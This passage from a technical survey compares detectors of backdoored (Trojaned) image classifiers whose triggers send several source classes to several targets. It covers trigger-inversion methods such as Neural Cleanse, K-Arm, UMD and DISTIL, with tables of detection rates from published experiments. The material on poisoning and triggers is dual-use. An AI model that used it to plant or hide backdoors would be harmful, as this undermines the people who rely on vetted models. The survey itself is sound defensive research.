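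A later experiment comes closer to a test with a single trigger. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the maximum margin to networks whose neurons communicate through separate pulses instead of continuous values. Each neuron accumulates charge and sends a pulse when the charge reaches a threshold. The adapted method replaces the class scores with the average charge of the output neurons over time.

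They tested ten clean networks and ten with a cyclic all-to-all Trojan on recordings of hand gestures in eleven classes. All pairs of classes used the same fixed type of trigger. The full ROC-AUC was 0.8397, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but below the minimum of 0.988 in the experiment with separate triggers. When the Trojans had a single target class, the detector's usual test for one unusual class found all 30 Trojaned gesture networks and flagged one of ten clean ones.

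The mapping alone may not explain the lower figure. The all-to-all trigger worked on only 63.86% of pictures on average, and a Trojan that the network has learned poorly probably leaves a weaker trace. Li and colleagues doubled the amount of poisoned data, but the attack success rate fell to 11.81%. The result also may not apply to ordinary image classifiers, because spiking networks differ from them.

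### Four detectors on 280 networks

The X-to-X comparison by Xiang and colleagues is a more direct test of existing detectors. For each combination of mapping and trigger, they trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs or Imagenette. One trigger was a faint X across the whole picture. The other was a small patch, 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, with random colours and a random position for each attack. After excluding attacks that had mostly failed, they had 280 Trojaned networks, plus ten clean ones for each dataset.

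Each source class had the same number of poisoned pictures, such as 300 on CIFAR-10, whatever the mapping. Attacks with more targets therefore didn't have fewer examples of each source-target pair to learn from, a shortage that may explain some of the weaker all-to-all attacks in other studies. The patch attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 99.7% of the time with one target and 91.4% with random all-to-all targets.

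Besides Neural Cleanse, the comparison included three other detectors that search for triggers:

- **ABS** (Artificial Brain Stimulation) first looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of one class when they become active. It then searches for a trigger that activates those neurons and measures how many pictures the trigger sends to the class. If ABS recovered the exact trigger of an all-to-all Trojan and tried it on one picture from each of ten classes, only one picture would reach any given target.
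- **PT-RED** is the method from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. It searches for a faint pattern for each pair of classes, but its statistical test assumes that all the planted pairs share one target.
- **K-Arm** looks for a trigger for each possible target without assuming how many source classes there are. It reports a Trojan if the trigger is smaller than a chosen threshold.

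The table gives the percentage of Trojaned networks that each detector flagged, and the last column gives the percentage of clean networks flagged. A dash means the researchers chose the threshold themselves to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The three partial mappings were 2-to-2, 5-to-5 and 8-to-8 on CIFAR-10, 20-to-20, 30-to-30 and 40-to-40 on traffic signs, and 3-to-3, 5-to-5 and 8-to-8 on Imagenette.

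| Pictures | Detector | All-to-one | Small partial | Medium partial | Large partial | Random all-to-all | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 55 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ABS | 90 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 20 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | PT-RED | 55 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | K-Arm | 100 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 45 | – |
| Traffic signs | Neural Cleanse | 85 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 10 |
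| Traffic signs | ABS | 35 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 10 | – |
| Traffic signs | PT-RED | 65 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 55 | 80 |
| Traffic signs | K-Arm | 100 | 95 | 85 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Imagenette | Neural Cleanse | 85 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Imagenette | ABS | 100 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 70 | – |
| Imagenette | PT-RED | 60 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Imagenette | K-Arm | 90 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 80 | – |

Every detector found fewer Trojans, on average, when there were several targets. Neural Cleanse lost most of its ability to detect Trojans even on the smallest partial mappings. Those mappings still leave many non-target classes to compare against, which supports the explanation that its search for triggers fails before it compares their sizes.

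On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of clean networks but only 20 to 30% of Trojaned networks with several target classes. On traffic signs, PT-RED flagged 80% of clean networks but at most 55% of those with several targets. In both cases an alarm would, if anything, make a many-to-many Trojan less likely, although ten clean networks are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

Most of the other percentages are based on 20 networks, so a five-point difference is one network. The last two mappings on Imagenette have only ten networks each, because the researchers left out the patch attacks there. That omission may explain why K-Arm and ABS seem to improve from the medium to the large partial mapping, if they were better at finding the faint X than the patch. PT-RED is designed for faint patterns, yet it found none of the ten all-to-all Trojans that used one. The type of trigger can't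 explain that failure, and a likely cause is PT-RED's assumption of a single target class.

### Why K-Arm falls least on average

K-Arm found 20 out of 20 all-to-one Trojans on CIFAR-10 but only 9 out of 20 with random all-to-all mappings. Even so, it had the best average detection rate of the four detectors on each of the three image datasets. Averaged over the datasets, K-Arm's mean detection rate on the other four mappings was 22 percentage points lower than its all-to-one rate, compared with drops of 25 points for PT-RED, 40 for ABS and 51 for Neural Cleanse. PT-RED's drop looks small partly because it found only 55 to 65% of the all-to-one Trojans. On CIFAR-10, K-Arm's rate dropped by more points than PT-RED's or Neural Cleanse's.

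Xiang and colleagues suggest that K-Arm did well because it can reconstruct the trigger of a one-to-one attack. Every X-to-X attack consists of one-to-one attacks that share a trigger, so finding any one of them is enough to flag the network. They also state that K-Arm can't detect attacks with more than one target class, but their results contradict this.

Searching for individual pairs can't be the whole explanation, because PT-RED does so too. K-Arm has a second advantage, which is that it compares the size of a trigger with a fixed threshold instead of with the other classes in the same network. It therefore needs no unaffected classes, much like MM-BD with a calibrated threshold. The four detectors differ in both respects:

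| Detector | Can search for a trigger with only one source class | Works without unaffected classes for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | No |
| ABS | No | Yes |
| PT-RED | Yes | No |
| K-Arm | Yes | Yes |

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the four detectors also differ in their search methods and in how many clean pictures they use. A better test would pair one search method with each kind of threshold and run both versions on the same networks.

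K-Arm also benefited from a fixed threshold that a buyer couldn't have set. Xiang and colleagues set it separately for each set of pictures and each type of trigger, using networks they knew to be clean or Trojaned, to catch as many Trojans as possible at a 5% false positive rate. A buyer knows neither the trigger type nor which other networks are clean. The thresholds for Neural Cleanse and PT-RED were set without such information, so part of K-Arm's lead comes from the conditions of the test. UMD, the detector that Xiang and colleagues propose in the same paper, avoids the need for this information by looking for groups of pairs that share a trigger.

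### Trigger inversion in TrojAI

K-Arm came out of the TrojAI programme, where searching every class took too long. Reese and colleagues explain that K-Arm works on one possible target at a time and chooses after each round which to work on next. It favours classes whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes chooses another in case the early rounds were misleading. In one TrojAI network, the true target had the smallest trigger after the first round, but in another its trigger was larger than those of many other classes until the fifth. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, and slightly improved accuracy.

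The final report divides trigger inversion into three approaches. Some methods change the input directly until the label changes. This is fast but can miss complicated triggers. Others, such as ABS, first look for suspicious neurons, which is more precise but needs a lot of computation in large networks. A third group searches for patterns in the network's internal representation of a picture. These methods can find triggers such as photo filters, but may not work equally well on different architectures.

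Trigger-inversion detectors took first place in Rounds 6 and 7, which tested text networks, in Round 13, which tested object detectors, and in the two rounds with large language models. These wins support the programme's favourable view of trigger inversion, but none involved image classifiers. For image classification, the report says that TopoTrigger, which favours compact triggers with few separate parts, clearly outperformed other published methods of its time on Rounds 1 and 4, where each trigger had a single target.

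TrojAI also made it easier to detect Trojans without comparing classes. The teams had training networks labelled as clean or Trojaned, so they could learn what a suspicious trigger looked like and set a threshold in advance. TopoTrigger, for instance, passes the shape, colour and effect of its reconstructed triggers to a separate classifier trained on such examples, and its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of examples. A team could do well in these rounds by finding one convincing trigger for one target, without checking whether the same trigger sent other classes to different targets. The closest available test of a TrojAI method on many-to-many mappings is therefore the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, in which K-Arm found between 45 and 80% of the random all-to-all Trojans.

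## Can a detector recover many source and target pairs at once?

K-Arm can flag a many-to-many Trojan after finding a trigger for one of its class pairs, but it doesn't identify the other pairs. UMD (unsupervised model detection), which Xiang and colleagues designed for X-to-X attacks, looks for all the pairs. The attacker used the same trigger for every pair, so a trigger recovered for one should also work for the others.

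UMD works in four steps:

1. Search for a trigger for every ordered pair of classes.
2. Test each trigger on all the other pairs.
3. Select a set of pairs whose triggers work on each other but not on pairs outside the set.
4. Check whether the triggers in this set are unusually small.

The defender needs only 10 to 20 clean pictures of each class, and no other networks for comparison.

### Testing a trigger on other pairs

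For a source class s and a target class t, UMD searches for the smallest change that makes the network classify pictures of class s as class t. UMD can use any search method. Xiang and colleagues ran it once with PT-RED's search for faint patterns and once with Neural Cleanse's search for patches, and counted the network as Trojaned if either run flagged it.

The goal in both searches is to move 90% of the pictures to the target class. A goal of 100% would be too strict, because even the attacker's own trigger usually fails to move every picture in an all-to-all Trojan.

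The transferability from pair a to pair b measures how well the trigger found for a works on b:

T_ab = share of clean pictures of class s_b that the network labels t_b after adding trigger δ_a

Here s_b and t_b are the source and target of pair b, and δ_a is the trigger found for pair a.

Suppose a network with four classes has a cyclic Trojan that changes label 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0. It also has a natural Trojan, a small patch that makes pictures of class 2 look like class 0. The table shows made-up transferabilities for these five of the 12 ordered pairs.

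| Trigger found for | Tested on 0→1 | Tested on 1→2 | Tested on 2→3 | Tested on 3→0 | Tested on 2→0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1 | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1→2 | 0.9 | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2→3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3→0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| 2→0 (natural) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |

The trigger found for 0→1 also sends 80% of the 1s to class 2 and 90% of the 2s to class 3. The natural trigger sends 40% of the 3s to class 0 because it makes pictures look more like class 0, but it has almost no effect for the other cyclic pairs.

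### Growing a set of pairs

UMD scores a possible set A of pairs with

H(A) = min over a in A of [average of T_ab and T_ba over all other pairs b in A] − max over c outside A of [average of T_ac over all pairs a in A]

The first term measures how strongly the set's most weakly connected pair is connected to the rest. The second measures how well the set's triggers work on the outside pair where they work best. A good set has a high first term and a low second term. No class may be the source of two pairs in the set.

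In the example, the weakest cyclic pairs average 0.83. The natural pair is outside the set, and the cyclic triggers work on it only 7.5% of the time. If the triggers work no better on the other seven pairs, H is 0.76.

Dropping 3→0 from the set would raise the first term to 0.85, but H would fall to 0.02 because the set's triggers work 83% of the time on 3→0, which would then be an outside pair. Without the second term, UMD would tend to stop at the two best-connected pairs. Replacing 2→3 with the natural pair gives H = −0.53, because the natural pair is weakly connected to the set, while 2→3 is now outside the set and strongly connected to it.

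The possible sets of pairs are as numerous as the X-to-X mappings, too many to score one by one. UMD therefore starts with two pairs that transfer well and repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest H. It keeps the best set it finds along the way, and runs the procedure five times from different starting points. The pseudocode considers only sets of three or more pairs, although the text describes sets of at least two. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, UMD must have included at least one wrong pair in the set it reported for every 2-to-2 Trojan it identified.

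### Checking the size of the triggers

UMD selects a set in every network, including clean ones, so it still has to decide whether the set comes from an attack. Let z_a be the size of the trigger found for pair a. UMD uses the reciprocal 1/z_a, which makes small triggers stand out as large values:

M = median of 1/z_a over all pairs outside A

σ = median of |1/z_a − M| over all pairs outside A

r = (median of 1/z_a over all pairs in A − M) / (1.4826 × σ)

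The anomaly score r resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, but UMD compares pairs instead of classes and excludes the suspicious pairs from the baseline. Even an all-to-all Trojan on ten classes therefore leaves 80 unaffected pairs for comparison.

The alarm threshold rises with N, the number of pairs outside the set:

θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, and β is the intended false positive rate, usually 5%. The threshold rises with the number of comparisons, from 1.64 for one comparison to 3.22 for the 80 pairs left after removing an all-to-all set on ten classes, and 4.02 for the 1,763 left on 43 classes. This avoids the extra false alarms that Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold of 2 can cause.

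Suppose the cyclic triggers in the example have sizes 9, 10, 10 and 11. The natural trigger has size 10, and the other seven have sizes 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The median reciprocal is 0.1 inside the set and 0.0191 outside it, and σ is 0.0034. The score is about 16, far above the threshold of 2.49 for eight outside pairs, so UMD reports a Trojan with the four cyclic pairs.

A clean network with the same natural Trojan might have a best set of 2→0, 1→0 and 3→0, with trigger sizes of 10, 45 and 50. If the nine triggers outside the set have sizes 40, 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65 and 70, the score is 1.8, below the threshold of 2.53. The natural pair would have scored 30 if tested alone, but taking the median of the set prevents one natural Trojan from causing an alarm.

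This protection fails if most pairs in the set have small natural triggers. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in a normally trained ImageNet network would work for almost every pair with its target class, so UMD would find the same kind of set as for an all-to-one Trojan. A natural cycle seems much less likely, because a shared push towards one class can't produce it. A recovered set that contains a cycle should be stronger evidence of tampering than a set with one target, but the anomaly score doesn't distinguish between them.

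### What the transferability theorem guarantees

Xiang and colleagues also prove that, in a set of class pairs with different sources, a trigger that is optimal for one pair transfers to the others with the lowest possible average error if and only if it is also optimal for the whole set. If an attack succeeds perfectly, the attacker's trigger meets this condition for the attack's pairs. Transferability from one Trojan pair to another is then at least as high as from a Trojan pair to a pair outside the attack.

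The guarantee requires an ideal case in which the network follows the attacker's mapping as accurately as any classifier could and the search finds an optimal trigger. In the experiments, average attack success rates ranged from 81% to almost 100%. A real search stops once it reaches its goal of 90%, and for a Trojan pair it could also find a natural trigger that doesn't transfer.

"At least as high" also allows the two transferabilities to be equal, as they may be when a trigger causes a lot of collateral damage. The theorem doesn't limit transferability between pairs outside the attack, so it doesn't rule out false alarms in clean networks. Only experiments can show how often those occur.

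### The cost of searching every pair

A network with K classes requires K(K − 1) trigger searches. UMD also calculates a transferability from each pair to every other pair. The last column of the table assumes ten clean pictures per class.

| Classes | Trigger searches | Transferabilities | Pictures to classify for the transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 8,010 | 9,000 |
| 43 | 1,806 | 3,259,830 | 776,580 |
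| 130 | 16,770 | 281,216,130 | 21,801,000 |

The detector saves computation by doing many transfer tests at once. When it adds a trigger to the ten pictures of one class, the resulting labels give the transferability for every target. The searches take most of the time, since each one runs the network many times and calculates how to adjust the trigger.

On one graphics card, UMD took about 2.5 hours to scan a traffic-sign network with 43 classes and 4.3 hours to scan an Imagenette network with ten. It averaged about 5 seconds per pair for traffic signs and almost 3 minutes per pair for Imagenette, whose pictures have 49 times as many pixels. At the Imagenette speed, scanning a classifier for the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, which have 999,000 ordered pairs, would take more than five years. Xiang and colleagues suggest borrowing K-Arm's method of concentrating on the most promising searches.

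### How often UMD finds the Trojan and its pairs

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on the same 280 Trojaned networks as Neural Cleanse, ABS, PT-RED and K-Arm. The table gives the percentage of networks UMD detected and, in brackets, the average percentage of Trojan pairs it recovered in the detected networks. The partial mappings are the same as in the earlier comparison.

| Pictures | All-to-one | Small partial | Medium partial | Large partial | Random all-to-all | Average detection | Clean networks flagged |
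|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 (93) | 90 (92) | 95 (100) | 85 (88) | 95 (98) | 91 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 95 (90) | 80 (72) | 90 (83) | 90 (79) | 100 (86) | 91 | 10 |
| Imagenette | 90 (96) | 75 (87) | 80 (75) | 80 (70) | 100 (65) | 85 | 20 |

UMD's average was higher than K-Arm's by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4 on traffic signs and 8 on Imagenette. K-Arm did better on several partial mappings and on all-to-one Trojans for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. UMD's largest advantage was on random all-to-all Trojans, of which it detected 95 to 100% and K-Arm detected 45 to 80%. UMD got these results without the labelled networks used to set K-Arm's threshold.

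Each detection rate is based on at most 20 networks. If a detector finds 18 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 68 and 99%. The rates for clean networks are even less certain, because each dataset has only ten of them. UMD flagged four of the 30 clean networks, which is consistent with a false positive rate between about 4 and 31%. The intended rate was 5%, but a network counted as Trojaned if either of two runs raised an alarm, which alone could raise the rate to nearly 10%.

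The pair recovery figures count only the networks that UMD detected as Trojaned. For example, on traffic signs it detected 80% of the 20-to-20 Trojans and recovered 72% of the pairs in those networks. That is about 58% of the pairs in all the attacked networks. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low recovery on Imagenette's all-to-all Trojans to natural Trojans.

The UMD paper doesn't report how many of the pairs UMD named were wrong, arguing that the false positive rate for pairs must be small because UMD selects at most K of them. Even with a small false positive rate, most of the selected pairs can be wrong. If UMD named ten pairs for a 2-to-2 Trojan, including both correct ones, the eight wrong pairs would be only 9% of the 88 unaffected pairs but 80% of the pairs it named.

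The recovered pairs can still help repair a network. Xiang and colleagues added each recovered trigger to clean pictures of its source class, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained the network on these pictures. For the four multi-target mappings on CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success rates to 11.2% or less, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. A few wrong pairs probably do little harm, because the pictures made from them also keep their correct labels.

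### Detection without the transfer step

Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with two simpler versions to find out how much transferability contributes. They used ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, plus ten networks Trojaned with faint-pattern triggers for each of four multi-target mappings.

| Version | Trojaned networks detected | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sizes only | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
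| Transferability as a second check on each pair | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Full UMD | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |

The version without transferability flags a network if any of its 90 triggers is unusually small. It flagged every clean network, which fits the finding by Tao and colleagues that natural Trojans are common in normally trained networks. A stricter threshold hardly helped. When the intended false positive rate was lowered from 5% to 0.1%, this version still flagged all ten clean networks, and the version with transferability flagged three.

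Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an even higher threshold might separate the Trojaned networks from the clean ones, but a buyer could not know where to set it. Selecting a set therefore helps mainly by making a standard threshold usable. The full version is slightly less sensitive, as it missed two Trojans that the simpler versions found.

UMD also works better with fewer clean pictures, as long as there is more than one per class. A trigger made to work on many pictures may include ordinary features of the target class, and these features then transfer between unaffected pairs with the same target. To avoid this, Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with around 15 pictures per class and halving the number if too many pairs show high transferability.

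The amount of poisoned data affected pair recovery more than detection. With 1,500 poisoned pictures, UMD detected all ten random all-to-all Trojans on CIFAR-10 but recovered only 70% of their pairs, because some pairs had a low attack success rate. With 3,000 pictures, it detected nine out of ten and recovered 92% of the pairs.

### Other triggers and adaptive attacks

UMD depends on a search that can imitate the trigger. For triggers that blend a second picture into the whole image, Xiang and colleagues searched for a change in the network's internal representation instead of the image's pixels. UMD then detected nine of ten networks for each of the four multi-target mappings.

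The UMD paper also reports tests on four attacks that it calls adaptive, with ten networks each. UMD detected all ten networks for two of the attacks, eight for a third and six for the fourth. Three of the attacks come from earlier papers and one is an ordinary one-to-one attack, so the results don't show how well UMD would work against an attacker who knows how it works.

One of the fully detected attacks was an N-to-N attack with three separate triggers per network. Xiang and colleagues extended UMD to select five sets instead of one. The extended version found 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two other sets.

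The one-to-one attack has only one Trojan pair, so its trigger should have no second pair to transfer to. UMD still detected eight of the ten because collateral damage created extra pairs with the same target. An attacker could prevent this damage during training, as NIST's testers did in the later TrojAI rounds.

### Searching with an image generator

In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent pair search that doesn't need a second pair. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually removes random noise until a picture appears. They argue that searching all possible pixel values often finds adversarial patterns instead of triggers. The generator has learned from real pictures, so it should favour more coherent patterns.

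For each source class s and target class t, DISTIL takes 50 steps from noise to a finished pattern. At each step, it pushes the pattern x in the direction that most increases

log [p_t(x) / p_s(x)]

where p_t and p_s are the probabilities that the suspect network gives to the target and source class. It also adds random noise at every step, to disrupt adversarial patterns that depend on exact pixel values. If the network doesn't assign the finished pattern to the target class with high confidence, DISTIL tries again, up to five times.

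It then adds the pattern δ to clean pictures of the source class and calculates

score(s, t) = average over pictures x of [p_t(x + δ) − p_s(x + δ)]

If the network gives the changed pictures an average probability of 0.90 for the target and 0.05 for the source, the score is 0.85. The network's overall score is the highest score of any pair. Mirzaei and colleagues call the method "data-free", but this applies only to generating the pattern, because the score requires clean pictures.

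DISTIL can in principle detect any X-to-X mapping, since one pair is enough for an alarm. But it doesn't recover the mapping, because it neither tests a pattern on other pairs nor groups pairs that share a trigger. Taking the highest score of all pairs also brings back the problem of natural Trojans. The junco's eye and beak described in *EX-RAY* are features of real pictures, so a generator trained on real pictures might find such a trigger more easily than a pixel search would.

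### DISTIL's results on TrojAI

The table shows the scores that Mirzaei and colleagues report for four detectors on the TrojAI image rounds. It omits the Round 0 dry run, in which K-Arm also scored highest.

| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTIL | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| K-Arm | 90.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| UMD | 79.2 | 75.2 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 48.6 |
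| Neural Cleanse | 72.1 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 | 52.9 |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but the supplement to *DISTIL* labels the same DISTIL numbers average ROC-AUC over ten runs. The two measures can differ considerably, so the scores are hard to compare with results from other papers.

DISTIL's clearest advantage is in Round 11, which has up to 130 classes. Much of that advantage seems to come from the generator. When Mirzaei and colleagues guided DISTIL's search with clean pictures, it scored 83.9 in that round with the generator and 57.4 when it searched the pixels directly. They chose some settings using TrojAI's training networks. With fixed settings, the standard version's score fell from 80.4 to 73.3, still well above K-Arm's.

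UMD scored no better than guessing in Round 11. This is probably because most of the round's triggers have a single source class and the testers suppressed collateral damage, so UMD has no set of pairs to find. That can't be the only reason, because Neural Cleanse also scored close to 50. Mirzaei and colleagues write that they compared only the triggers estimated by other methods, without additional components. They may mean only their tests of repair and target prediction, but if they did the same for detection, they left out the step that groups UMD's pairs.

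None of these rounds contains a single trigger with several targets, so Mirzaei and colleagues tested all-to-all mappings separately. Across eleven types of attack, DISTIL scored between 81.3 and 90.8, with an average of 86.5. It averaged 88.5 on their main collection of networks, which mostly have all-to-one or one-to-one Trojans. A drop of two points would be small, but the supplement doesn't state which images or how many networks the all-to-all test used. It also doesn't give any other detector's score on this test, so we don't know whether UMD, which was designed for these mappings, would have done better.

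### Searching fewer pairs

The full version of DISTIL took an average of 14.4 hours per network in Round 11. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the class whose internal representation is least similar to the target's. For a network with K classes, this reduces the number of searches from K(K − 1) to K. The average time fell to about 12 minutes, close to the 15 minutes that NIST's server allowed.

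In Mirzaei and colleagues' own tests, the faster version scored 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than the full version on every round, though they say it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. The faster version could also miss many-to-many Trojans. In a random all-to-all mapping on ten classes, the least similar class has about a one-in-nine chance of being the true source for a given target. If these chances are independent, the faster version would test none of the ten Trojan pairs about 31% of the time.

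Other detectors don't search for triggers. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, present DFBScanner, which examines only the weights and constants of a network's last layer and takes about a millisecond. They tested it on more than 5,000 Trojaned networks, including all-to-all ones, and report a detection rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%. These figures combine the two types of mapping. DFBScanner flags the most suspicious class as the target, so for an all-to-all Trojan a buyer would learn at most one of the targets and none of the sources.

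## Can a detector work without assuming any mapping?

UMD and DISTIL search the class pairs because the attacker's choice of pairs is unknown. A detector can avoid this search by taking one measurement of the whole network and ignoring which wrong labels appear. Edraki and colleagues built such a detector around the common axis they had found under both many-to-one and many-to-many mappings. A later method, TRODO, measures how easily a network's confidence rises on pictures that belong to none of its classes.

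### One change for every picture

The Odyssey detector looks for a single change r that pushes many clean pictures across a decision boundary:

1. Choose a random batch of clean pictures with known labels, and start with r = 0.
2. For each picture x in the batch, use DeepFool's linear approximation to estimate the shortest step t(x + r) from x + r to the nearest boundary.
3. Scale every step to length 1, add them all to r, and rescale r to a fixed length ξ:

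   r ← r + Σ t(x + r) / ‖t(x + r)‖

   r ← ξ · r / ‖r‖

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network misclassifies more than a share ρ of the changed batch, or until the maximum number of rounds.
5. Add r to the remaining clean pictures. Report a Trojan if the error rate is at least δ.

The main tests used a batch of 40 images per class, at most ten rounds, and ρ = δ = 0.5. The length ξ was 10 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for the smaller greyscale images of MNIST and FashionMNIST. Spread evenly over all pixel values, either length changes each value by about 0.18.

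Step 3 works best when the pictures' unit steps point in similar directions. Suppose four two-pixel pictures have the unit steps (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). They add up to (3, 1), which points mostly along the first pixel. If one of the horizontal steps pointed the other way, the sum would be (1, 1), and the change would suit none of the pictures well. The detector therefore needs steps that share an axis and point the same way along it.

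The usual method for finding a universal adversarial perturbation goes through the images one at a time, each time adding the smallest further change that makes the network misclassify the current image. The Odyssey detector instead computes one step for each image from the same starting point and weights the steps equally. Edraki and colleagues call the two methods "inherently different", but both produce a single perturbation meant to work on many images. In effect, the detector tests whether a universal perturbation of a given size works unusually well, so it could also flag a clean network that is vulnerable to one.

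### Accuracy by mapping

The table gives the percentage of networks in each group that the detector classified correctly, and the spread Edraki and colleagues report across five parts of the collection.

| Networks | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 100 ± 0 | 80.2 ± 2.8 |
| Many-to-one | 96.1 ± 2.2 | 81.6 ± 7.8 | 91.8 ± 5.1 |
| Many-to-many | 99.4 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 6.9 | 92.7 ± 2.8 |
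| Mixed | 97.8 ± 3.0 | 71.0 ± 8.3 | 96.4 ± 4.7 |

On CIFAR-10 the detector made few errors under any mapping, and its overall accuracy was 98.7%. Neural Cleanse reached 66.8% on the same collection and found only 41% of the Trojans. The differences between mappings are mostly no larger than the spread, and their direction varies. Many-to-many Trojans were slightly easier to find than many-to-one Trojans on CIFAR-10 and somewhat harder on FashionMNIST.

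The dataset affected the results more than the mapping did. On FashionMNIST, the detector raised no false alarms but missed 18 to 29% of the Trojans. On MNIST, it flagged about one in five clean networks. The detector used the same ξ and δ for both datasets, and these values were too strict for FashionMNIST and too lenient for MNIST.

### Why wider margins don't hide many-to-many Trojans

On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, clean pictures lie further from the nearest boundary in many-to-many networks than in clean networks, which should make the many-to-many networks harder to fool. The 2020 version of the paper gave two reasons why the detector should work: a dominant direction and a smaller margin. The 2021 journal version explains the detector using only the dominant direction.

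A rough calculation supports the change. If a boundary is flat and a picture lies at distance d from it, a push of length ξ crosses the boundary when

ξ cos θ > d

where θ is the angle between the push and the shortest path to the boundary. The average distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.918 for clean networks and 0.974 for many-to-many networks. With ξ = 10, the push has to lie within 84.7 degrees of the shortest path in the first case and within 84.4 degrees in the second. The wider margin therefore costs only about a third of a degree. A push in a random direction would typically move a CIFAR-10 picture just 0.18 towards or away from its boundary, about a fifth of what it needs. Whether the push works depends mainly on how well the directions for different pictures agree.

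All the source classes in a many-to-many Trojan share one trigger, so the same pattern can cause mistakes on pictures from each of them. The detector counts any wrong label as a mistake, so it doesn't matter that the pictures end up in different classes.

The greyscale results also suggest that distance alone doesn't determine whether the push fools a network. Clean FashionMNIST networks have an average margin of 0.27, compared with 1.06 for MNIST, and the push had the same length for both. It fooled about 20% of clean MNIST networks on half of the pictures, but no clean FashionMNIST networks. Different scaling of the pixel values could explain part of this difference. A more direct test would measure the length of the summed unit steps under each mapping.

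### How much depends on the settings

Edraki and colleagues varied the three settings one at a time on CIFAR-10. The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | Accuracy at each value |
|---|---|
| Length of the change, ξ | 5: 63.8; 7.5: 76.1; 10: 98.7; 12.5: 69.4; 15: 60.7 |
| Batch error rate that ends the search, ρ | 0.3: 53.4; 0.4: 60.9; 0.5: 98.7; 0.6: 86.6; 0.7: 86.5 |
| Error rate that raises an alarm, δ | 0.2: 57.1; 0.3: 89.5; 0.4: 98.1; 0.5: 98.7; 0.6: 95.2; 0.7: 90.4; 0.8: 84.9 |

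They conclude that the detector is not overly sensitive to its settings. That is fair for δ between 0.4 and 0.6, but hardly for ξ, where a change of 25% in either direction lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points. Accuracy is low for small ρ because a search that stops once 40% of the batch is misclassified will often leave the error rate on the other pictures below the 50% needed for an alarm.

Raising ξ from 10 to 12.5 lowered the share of Trojans caught from 98% to 76%. This result is stranger, because one would expect a longer push to fool more networks and so catch more Trojans. Perhaps the longer push fools half of the batch in the first round, and the search stops before it finds a good direction.

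The values used for the main CIFAR-10 result are the best in all three rows, and the comparison used networks from the same collection. A buyer with one unfamiliar network has no such collection. The detector needs no training on example networks, but choosing ξ for a new task probably still requires clean and Trojaned examples.

### Pictures that belong to no class

In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024) present TRODO and describe it as independent of both trigger and label mapping. An out-of-distribution picture doesn't come from the kind of data the network was trained on. Ideally, a ten-class network gives each class a probability near 10% for such a picture. The researchers expect poisoned training to create "blind spots", where the network confidently assigns a class to pictures that belong to none. In support of this,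 they found that adding the attackers' triggers to unrelated pictures made Trojaned networks much more confident in classifying them.

TRODO doesn't know the trigger, so it looks for a change that has the same effect:

1. Take a few clean pictures and distort each one heavily, by warping it, rotating it, and cutting out a piece and pasting it elsewhere, in random order.
2. Record the network's confidence c(x), the highest probability it gives to any class.
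3. Change the picture in ten steps, each chosen to raise this confidence, while keeping the total change within a limit ε. Call the result x*.
4. Average the gain over all the distorted pictures:

   S = average of [c(x*) − c(x)]

If the confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.90, for example, the gain for that picture is 0.75. Like the Odyssey detector, TRODO accepts any class, so a Trojan with ten targets can raise S as much as one with a single target. TRODO-Zero, the version that works without clean pictures, distorts photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection with 200 classes.

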